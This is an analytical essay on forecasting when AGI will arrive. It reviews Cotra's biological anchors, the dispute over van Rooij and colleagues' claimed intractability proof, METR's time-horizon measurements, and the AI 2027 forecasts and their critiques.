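The unadjusted count for a human lifetime, $10^{24}$, and the count for evolution, $10^{41}$, are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes about 56 years if effective compute doubles every year, and 17 years if it grows tenfold every year. A thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by ten years in the first case and three in the second.

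Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computation AGI needs, it is less sensitive to errors in that amount than to errors in how fast computation grows. The growth rate turned out to matter more than either the horizon length, which Cotra called her largest uncertainty, or the anchors, which most early readers argued about.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

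Her most important reason was that she thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model would only need to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems would soon help to build ones that could do the rest. This also made long horizons less necessary, because a model that speeds up AI research can learn from the huge amount of code that people have already written, and it may not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. She therefore gave more weight to a model trained much like GPT-3, at roughly the size of a brain.

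Some of her reasons were about the rate of progress. Profitable AI products would attract more investment in chips and research than a simple trend line suggested, and AI might begin to do some of that research. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two more years. Another reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that error equals about two and a half years of growth.

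DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" research pointed the other way. It found that developers could get better results from the same computation by using smaller models and more data. Cotra's method sets the size of the model from the brain and then calculates how much data a model of that size needs, so the finding raised her estimate of the computation required. Several readers thought this was backwards, because a more efficient way to train models had lengthened the forecast even though nobody had to build a model the size of a brain.

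Cotra acknowledged pressures on her in both directions. She thought a big revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and hardly anyone had told her that hers were too short. In November 2026 she extrapolated again, this time from METR's measurement of AI-driven research at Anthropic.

### The input that went wrong

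Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the assumed growth rates with measured ones, drawing on a review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's estimates of spending growth and the price of computation were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies also letting training runs last longer.

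Her large error was assuming that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, when the measured figure is about 200%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* similarly puts the gain from better training techniques and data at about threefold a year. Over ten years, the difference between 30% and 200% compounds to a factor of about 4,000.

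Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation newer programs needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a 2012 program. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly, as they had on this narrow test. Later research found that measured progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, and even the unadjusted 70% would have been far too low. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

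We can see the effect by estimating when effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor, which is eleven orders of magnitude above the roughly $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP that GPT-3 used in 2020.

| Growth of effective compute | Source of the rate | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | Cotra's long-run trends | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold a year | What Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Alexander | 2040 |
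| 10.7-fold a year | Epoch AI's measurements, 2020 to 2025 | 2031 |

The two assumed rates probably differ because Cotra expected spending to rise fastest before 2025. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which also relies on Epoch AI's data, gives a measured rate of about 12-fold a year. It applies this rate to Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's that adds a term for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's median had been 2043. According to Alexander, Epoch AI's numbers bring it forward to 2030.

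Some people had questioned these inputs early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two growth rates, and mentioned in passing that the rate for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update asked whether she had seen newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) reran the model with different inputs and found 2025 to 2040 to be the most likely period. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters also differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithms.

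Hobbhahn's best criticism was that Cotra entered core growth rates as single fixed values, even though she spread her estimate of the compute requirement over dozens of orders of magnitude. A range of rates would have widened the forecast and given early dates more probability. With fixed rates, her model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

### Yudkowsky's objection

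Eliezer Yudkowsky thought better inputs would not help. In his 2021 dialogue on biology-inspired timelines, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody uses that figure to predict when AGI will arrive, because brains and computers use energy very differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, so the amount a brain performs does not determine how much a differently built machine needs. That amount depends on what the machine's builders know, which changes over time.

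Yudkowsky used Hans Moravec's failed forecast as a warning. According to Alexander's summary of the dialogue, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but ignored the computation needed to train one. Cotra had corrected this mistake, but Yudkowsky worried that each forecaster in this tradition corrects the previous one's mistake and then trusts the new total, without evidence that it was the last mistake.

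He did make one rough biological argument of his own. Evolution produced intelligence by blind trial and error, while a child learns a great deal from little experience. He expected new methods to move machine learning from trial and error towards learning more like a child's, which would reduce the computation required. He argued that if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones sooner.

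*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) restates the objection with an example of ordinary estimation. Suppose someone estimates the number of car dealerships in America by multiplying five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two. Some errors cancel, so the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. The method works because everyone knows roughly how car sales work. If one of the guesses has no connection to reality, the answer won't have one either. The essay treats Cotra's nematodes as a sign of this problem, since the computation inside ancient worms has no obvious bearing on how to build AI.

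In his retrospective, Alexander had already argued that the nematodes hardly matter, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That is true of the median, but it doesn't answer the objection. If the middle anchor is also a guess about something nobody understands, removing the strange ones at either end doesn't make it more reliable.

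### The reply that the method only sets a bound

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that he thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how transformative AI would be developed. In his view, the method only puts a bound on the date, because training one gigantic model is an unusually crude way to build transformative AI and somebody may find a better way first. So if training such a model has even odds of being affordable by about 2050, transformative AI has at least even odds of being possible by then.

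On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky also listed conclusions that need fewer assumptions. AI models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so. If trends continued, even the report's most extreme requirements would probably become affordable this century.

This is the best defence of the report, because a bound allows for AGI to come earlier than the brain suggests, as Yudkowsky's main argument implies it could. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether even $10^{41}$ is a true maximum. Cotra counted the computing inside animals, but rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world they lived in, which could take far more computing.

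A bound of this kind also limits only how late the date is likely to be. It can support "probably by 2050", but it can't show that arrival by 2030 is unlikely, and Cotra's 8% for 2030 was an ordinary estimate rather than a bound. Many readers took the report as a reason to expect a wait of several decades, which a bound can't justify. Karnofsky didn't rely on the report alone. According to Epoch AI, he drew on several models and gave even odds of arrival by 2060, later than the bound suggests.

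### What training compute has passed so far

In 2022 Google trained its language model PaLM with about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than a human brain performs in 32 years on Cotra's central estimate. PaLM could write simple programs and explain jokes, but it was a long way from AGI. So the amount of computation a brain performs in a human lifetime was not enough to train AGI with the methods of 2022, as Cotra had expected.

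Cotra's adjusted anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so they should be compared with effective compute. Growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's $10^{28}$ around the end of 2024 and stands at roughly $10^{30}$ at the end of 2026, still about a hundred times below the short-horizon anchor. AI systems with this much effective compute can already solve open problems in mathematics, and some people in the industry say that AGI has arrived. If they are right, AGI required an amount of compute near the bottom of Cotra's range. Otherwise, most of her range remains open.

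Alexander thinks the evidence already rules out the shortest horizons, because METR's tests show AI completing tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how much data it takes to judge a change during training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do programming tasks that take people hours, which suggests that training with short horizons can produce more ability than she feared. Some of that ability came from reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed.

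Yudkowsky's prediction of better methods is also hard to judge. Alexander sees no new paradigm since 2020, but says Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come before 2050. The reply to Alexander argues that a new paradigm has already arrived, because developers now get large gains by letting models compute for longer before they answer. It cites estimates, which a chatbot attributed to Epoch AI, that GPT-5 used about $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP in training, less than the earlier GPT-4.5. One commenter objected that letting models compute for longer soon costs more than hiring people.

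Part of this dispute is about labels. Yudkowsky said that new ideas would reduce the computation needed, and Cotra's model had an input for that effect, which she set much too low. Yudkowsky was right about the size of the effect, but people could measure and extrapolate it, as Cotra thought, at least for five years.

Alexander is encouraged that correcting one or two growth rates brings the dates in a 2020 report into line with those that well-informed people give in 2026. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. But agreement with current opinion is a weak test, since many of the people who hold it are extrapolating the same trends. Measurements since 2020 have corrected Cotra's estimate of $r$ but barely tested her estimate of $D$. If effective compute keeps growing at the recent rate, it will rise from $10^{32}$ to $10^{37}$ FLOP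 between about 2028 and 2034, passing the anchors that carry three quarters of her weight.

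## The claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI cover a huge range, but a growing industry could eventually afford most of the amounts. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level intelligence is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. Their claim is much stronger than that of the surveyed researchers who doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. If they are right, $D$ is so large that the growth of computing power hardly matters.

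### Tractable problems, NP-hardness and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A method that needs $2^n$ steps does not qualify, because each extra bit of input doubles the work. For a 100-bit input, $n^3$ is a million steps and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

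NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as filling in a very large sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving one would give fast methods for all of NP. Most specialists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve it quickly could also solve another problem already known to be hard. For example, a calculator that can only add, subtract, square and divide by four can also multiply, because

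$$ab=\frac{(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

So if multiplication had no fast method, squaring could not have one either.

### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like people. Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do in different situations, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation $s$ with a behaviour $b$, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which describes how often each situation occurs and what people do in it.

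The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to take samples from $\mathcal{D}$ and a size limit $K$, and find a program $A$ no longer than $K$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \geq\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

Here $n$ is the number of bits that describe a situation, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the behaviours a person might show in situation $s$. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The required advantage $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$.

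Van Rooij and colleagues chose these generous conditions so that the result would be a lower bound on the difficulty. They argue that if Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable, a real developer with messy data and a higher standard to meet must face a task at least as hard.

### The steps of the proof

Their theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each input is a string of $n$ bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver is given a size limit $k$ and can draw labelled examples. It must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does: either some fast program within the limit predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. This problem is NP-hard because of a result Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

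Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve any case of Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the inputs as situations, the labels as behaviours, and $k$ as the size limit $K$.
2. Run the learning method several times, and get a program from each run.
3. Test every program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program does noticeably better than chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

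If a perfect short program exists, at least one run will very probably produce something better than chance, whereas no run can if there is no such program. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If that is impossible, as is usually assumed, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

### What van Rooij and colleagues infer

They conclude that nobody can truthfully call AGI inevitable, because inevitability would require a practical procedure that is sure to find it. They also think the theorem implies that existing AIs, because their training finished in a reasonable time, must be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They call such systems "decoys". They argue that building the mind in separate pieces would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

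They expect careful tests to keep exposing large differences between AI and people, and some tests have. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes neural networks that solved simple reasoning problems perfectly when new examples came from the training distribution but dropped to chance when they came from a different one. This weakness is real, but it gives the theorem little support, because in AI-by-Learning a program is tested on the same distribution it learned from, where these networks were perfect.

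### One letter for two distributions

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on those other distributions, and then step 2 would not work.

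The proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn, which they would need to do to prove that learning human-like intelligence is intractable.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" would not change the mathematics, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine cannot learn to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey.

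Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use, which counts against a defence that could be made of the proof, that behaviour is so varied it might as well be arbitrary. Someone predicting a person's chess moves, for instance, can rule out nearly all the illegal ones before seeing a single game. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated it as important that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. But this restriction excludes very little. It still allows behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can work out from its output, and no one has shown that people behave like that.

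This objection seems to refute the published proof, but Van Rooij and Guest have not withdrawn the claim. Their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* adds that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. It treats the theorem as established and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

### Learning a random table and learning a rule

How hard a function is to learn depends heavily on its structure. Suppose a machine has to learn a function that gives 0 or 1 for each of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. If a coin toss decided each answer, the machine can't infer the rest from the answers it has seen. To be right 90% of the time, it has to memorise 80% of the answers and guess the other 20%, getting half of those right.

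Now suppose the answer is 1 whenever the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. The machine knows that the rule has this form but doesn't know which positions count. Each example gives one equation about the unknown positions, and $n+10$ random examples are enough to find them all with probability above 99.9%.

| Bits in the input | Possible inputs | Different examples needed for 90% accuracy on the random table | Random examples needed to find the odd-or-even rule |
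|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 820 | 20 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | about 860 million | 40 |
| 100 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | about $10^{30}$ | 110 |

The machine does well on the rule because it starts with the right assumption about the rule's form. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some patterns an inductive bias. No bias helps with every problem, and this one is useless on the random table. But developers don't need a method that learns everything. The design of convolutional networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, suits natural images. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about AGI would probably have to address the possibility that some bias suits human behaviour equally well.

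Children learn to behave like the people around them in about twenty years, from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. If it is, a child's brain seems to run a method that can learn human behaviour. Engineers might take centuries to find a comparable method, but that is a much weaker claim than saying no such method can exist.

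*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) makes a similar argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This doesn't quite follow, because evolution may have used an enormous but finite amount of computation, which Cotra put at about $10^{41}$ FLOP. Children are the better counterexample because they learn from other people's behaviour, as Dr. Ingenia's AI would.

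### Why the size limit matters

The random table is hard to learn because it requires too many examples, whereas the cases behind the theorem require too much computation and are rather unlike anything AI developers do.

Hirahara's proof uses odd-or-even rules like the one above. He points out that finding a rule that fits the data is easy with Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would give the same answers. Writing down an odd-or-even rule takes about $n$ bits, one for each position. The size limit in the hard cases has to be lower than that, so the program must be shorter than the description of a single situation. If Dr. Ingenia had a little more memory, these particular cases would become easy.

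Developers of language models are in the opposite position, because a model's weights take up far more space than the text it reads at one time. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and could read about 2,000 word fragments at a time.

Later work may remove the size limit. In *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning*, Goldberg and Kabanets (2025) write that a proof of NP-hardness "remains elusive" when the learner may return a circuit of any polynomial size, but they think such learning is probably NP-hard. They show that a version of this hardness is equivalent to the existence of witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone who has solved a given puzzle can read it. Many cryptographers expect witness encryption to be possible.

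Other researchers are trying to get beyond the worst case. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, connects whether NP problems are hard on average with how hard it is, on average, to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits some data. This is closer to what a claim about AGI needs. But the average is over problems that some efficient procedure generates, and nobody has shown that learning human behaviour resembles those problems. Guerzhoy's objection would therefore still apply after both advances.

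### Why the theorem gives no date

Even a correct proof of this kind would not show when AGI will arrive. Intractability describes how the work grows as the input size $n$ increases without limit, not how much work a particular input takes. A method that takes $2^{n/1000}$ steps is too slow to count as tractable, but with $n=10{,}000$ it takes only 1,024 steps. A method that takes $n^{100}$ steps counts as tractable, even though with $n=10$ it takes $10^{100}$ steps, more than any computer could finish in practice.

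An AGI would only have to handle situations about as complicated as the ones people handle. To estimate a date from a hardness result, a forecaster would need to know how many steps learning takes for situations of that size, and the theorem doesn't give that number. Cotra's anchors are questionable, but they do give a figure.

Worst-case results have been a poor guide to what developers can train. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 theorem that, for a network with only three artificial neurons, deciding whether any choice of weights classifies a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). Developers still train networks with billions of weights, because they don't have to succeed on the hardest data anyone could construct.

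*10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI. That goes slightly too far, because modern encryption depends on problems that are hard at a fixed size. But cryptographers select those problems for their difficulty and estimate how much computation it would take to break a key of a given length. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP without breaking encryption.

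The same point undermines van Rooij and colleagues' claim that today's AI systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's very low standard. That standard concerns an advantage over chance as $n$ grows, so no single system of fixed size can pass or fail it. At the sizes people can test, the claim looks wrong, because a chatbot's reply is very often one that a person might give, while a random string of 200 letters almost never is.

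### What a sound proof would have to show

A sound proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", or at least some property of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy notes that without one, nobody can prove mathematically that a hard problem reduces to learning human behaviour. The proof would then have to show that every practical learning method fails on the distribution of human behaviour, including methods with a suitable inductive bias. To be relevant to dates, it would also have to quantify the computation required for a problem of realistic size.

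Guerzhoy considers a shortcut to proving intractability. People can carry out algorithms by hand, so some of their behaviour might be as hard to learn as any computation. But they usually need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may get much easier if the data include the written steps, and the problem may become artificial if they are left out. For example, no machine can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but no human can either, so the failure isn't evidence about intelligence. People also may not carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use ones that already exist as computer code, which a model could learn from directly.

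A proof that AGI is intractable would have to cover systems that aren't built to imitate people. In AI-by-Learning, a program succeeds by doing what a person might do, including making a person's mistakes, but AGI only has to perform at least as well as people. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a similar formal task in which any correct answer counts, and argues that the aim in most question-answering is to give a good answer, not to reproduce how often the demonstrator gives each one. Reinforcement learning moves further from imitation because it rewards a model's own successful attempts, so a proof that machines cannot learn to copy people would not rule it out.

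Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and nobody has shown that it is. He expects any demonstration of a human-level language system to come before a proof that such a system is possible.

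## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Forecasting a date requires knowing how capable AI systems are now and how quickly they are improving, which theorems about intractability don't provide. The best-documented forecast based on such measurements is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over a fictional company's programming and then its research. Its forecasters have publicly revised their dates several times since. Until August 2026, they relied mainly on METR's time horizon.

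### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon expresses an AI's ability in hours of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks used to measure it involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays people with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, which take people from a few seconds to more than 20 hours.

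An AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that an AI model completes a task of length $t$, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. When $t=h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p(t)$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h\times(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1 and about a tenth if $\beta$ is 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

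The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unsupervised, as is often assumed. AIs usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. An AI with a two-hour horizon also has better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and worse on others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

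### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The change of tasks accounts for part of that speed, since the older set gives 109 days for the period since 2024.

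*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about that release, calculated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies could not long sustain their rapid increase in the share of computation spent on reinforcement learning. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

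Even people close to the data underestimated this pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she withdrew the forecast, calling it much too conservative.

### How much the numbers can bear

The individual horizons are very imprecise. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate falls to about seven hours without the tasks METR has published, which might have been in the training data, though Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. Few tasks are long enough to test the best models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements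 above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change it. This could happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but the available data did not allow a test of that.

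Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so their progress in those years is less impressive than it looks. But the horizon then rose from two hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 ten months later, doubling about every four months even though it was well beyond the easier range.

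A larger difficulty is that most work doesn't resemble METR's tasks. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

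Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how well AI does their own staff's work. He estimates that the best models in September 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on the benchmark. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work. If the ratio stayed at 133, real work would trail the benchmark by seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. Naam also finds that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, and if that continues the lag will lengthen. He discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but that seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

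### From a horizon to a date

The forecasters' first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They separately forecast AGI, meaning AI that matches top human experts. They expect an AC to come first and to speed up the research that leads to AGI.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the same kind of calculation as for Cotra's anchors gives the wait for an AC:

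$$\text{years}=\text{doubling time in years}\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right).$$

Suppose the 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026, close to METR's figure for Anthropic's Mythos model, and an AC needs a horizon of 2,000 working hours, about a year of one person's work. The horizon then has to double 9.4 times. The table also shows the results if the requirement is three times as long, and if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

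| Required horizon | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each | Four months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 | May 2028 |
| 6,000 hours | 11.0 | December 2029 | September 2032 | July 2028 |

Tripling the requirement delays the AC by only six months at the faster steady rate and eleven months at the slower one. The arrival date depends more on the doubling time and on whether it shrinks.

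There are good reasons to expect the doubling time to shrink eventually. An AGI could presumably do tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. AI that helps with AI research could also shorten the time between doublings. Growth of this kind is called superexponential. But METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The forecasters were therefore predicting a change that had not yet appeared in the data.

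### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long review of the scenario's underlying simulation, which had only about 300 lines of code. The strongest objection was to the superexponential curve, which titotal argued largely determines the result whatever the starting data.

The last column of the table shows why. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes at most $4/0.1=40$ months. The horizon would become infinite by August 2029, whatever the present horizon is and whatever horizon an AC requires. Even a 180-fold error in the present horizon would change the forecast little. Starting from one minute instead of three hours would delay the 2,000-hour horizon by eight months, compared with 30 months under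 steady doubling.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had released an improved model shortly before the critique came out, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. The forecasters replied that theirs was the least bad model anyone had, and that publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and gave others something to improve. These are good reasons to publish a weak model, but titotal was mainly worried about people basing major life decisions on it.

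Other readers were similarly divided. *The practical value of flawed models* defended using such models, although its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That complaint is reasonable, since past data cannot show that a trend will never change, but it leaves the size of the change to the forecaster's judgement. The model's successor had the same problem. In January 2026 the METR author wrote that its parameter for how superexponential growth will be could move the AC anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data to set it.

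### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The scenario's title misled many people about what its authors expected. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later because their distributions were right-skewed. They added a note saying so in November 2025. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the AC, had been 2030. The model's estimate was December 2028, and he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. FutureSearch (2025), which worked with them on the timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did.

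During 2025, events seemed to favour the longer dates. GPT-5 came out in August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's superexponential curve reached four hours by the end of the year. A reply to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the curve. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, likewise judged that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without the very large jump that had seemed possible. Both readings were sensible at the time, but Mythos came fairly close to four hours by May 2026, so the curve was wrong by months rather than years.

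The forecasters released a new model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It projects effective compute from trends in computing, human research and AI's contribution to research, and uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) requires. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the AC was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Some news reports presented the later dates as a retreat. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the forecasters replied that they had never been confident of 2027.

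Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the forecasts the other way, bringing Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They gave four main causes. They switched to METR's new set of tasks and added three recent models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

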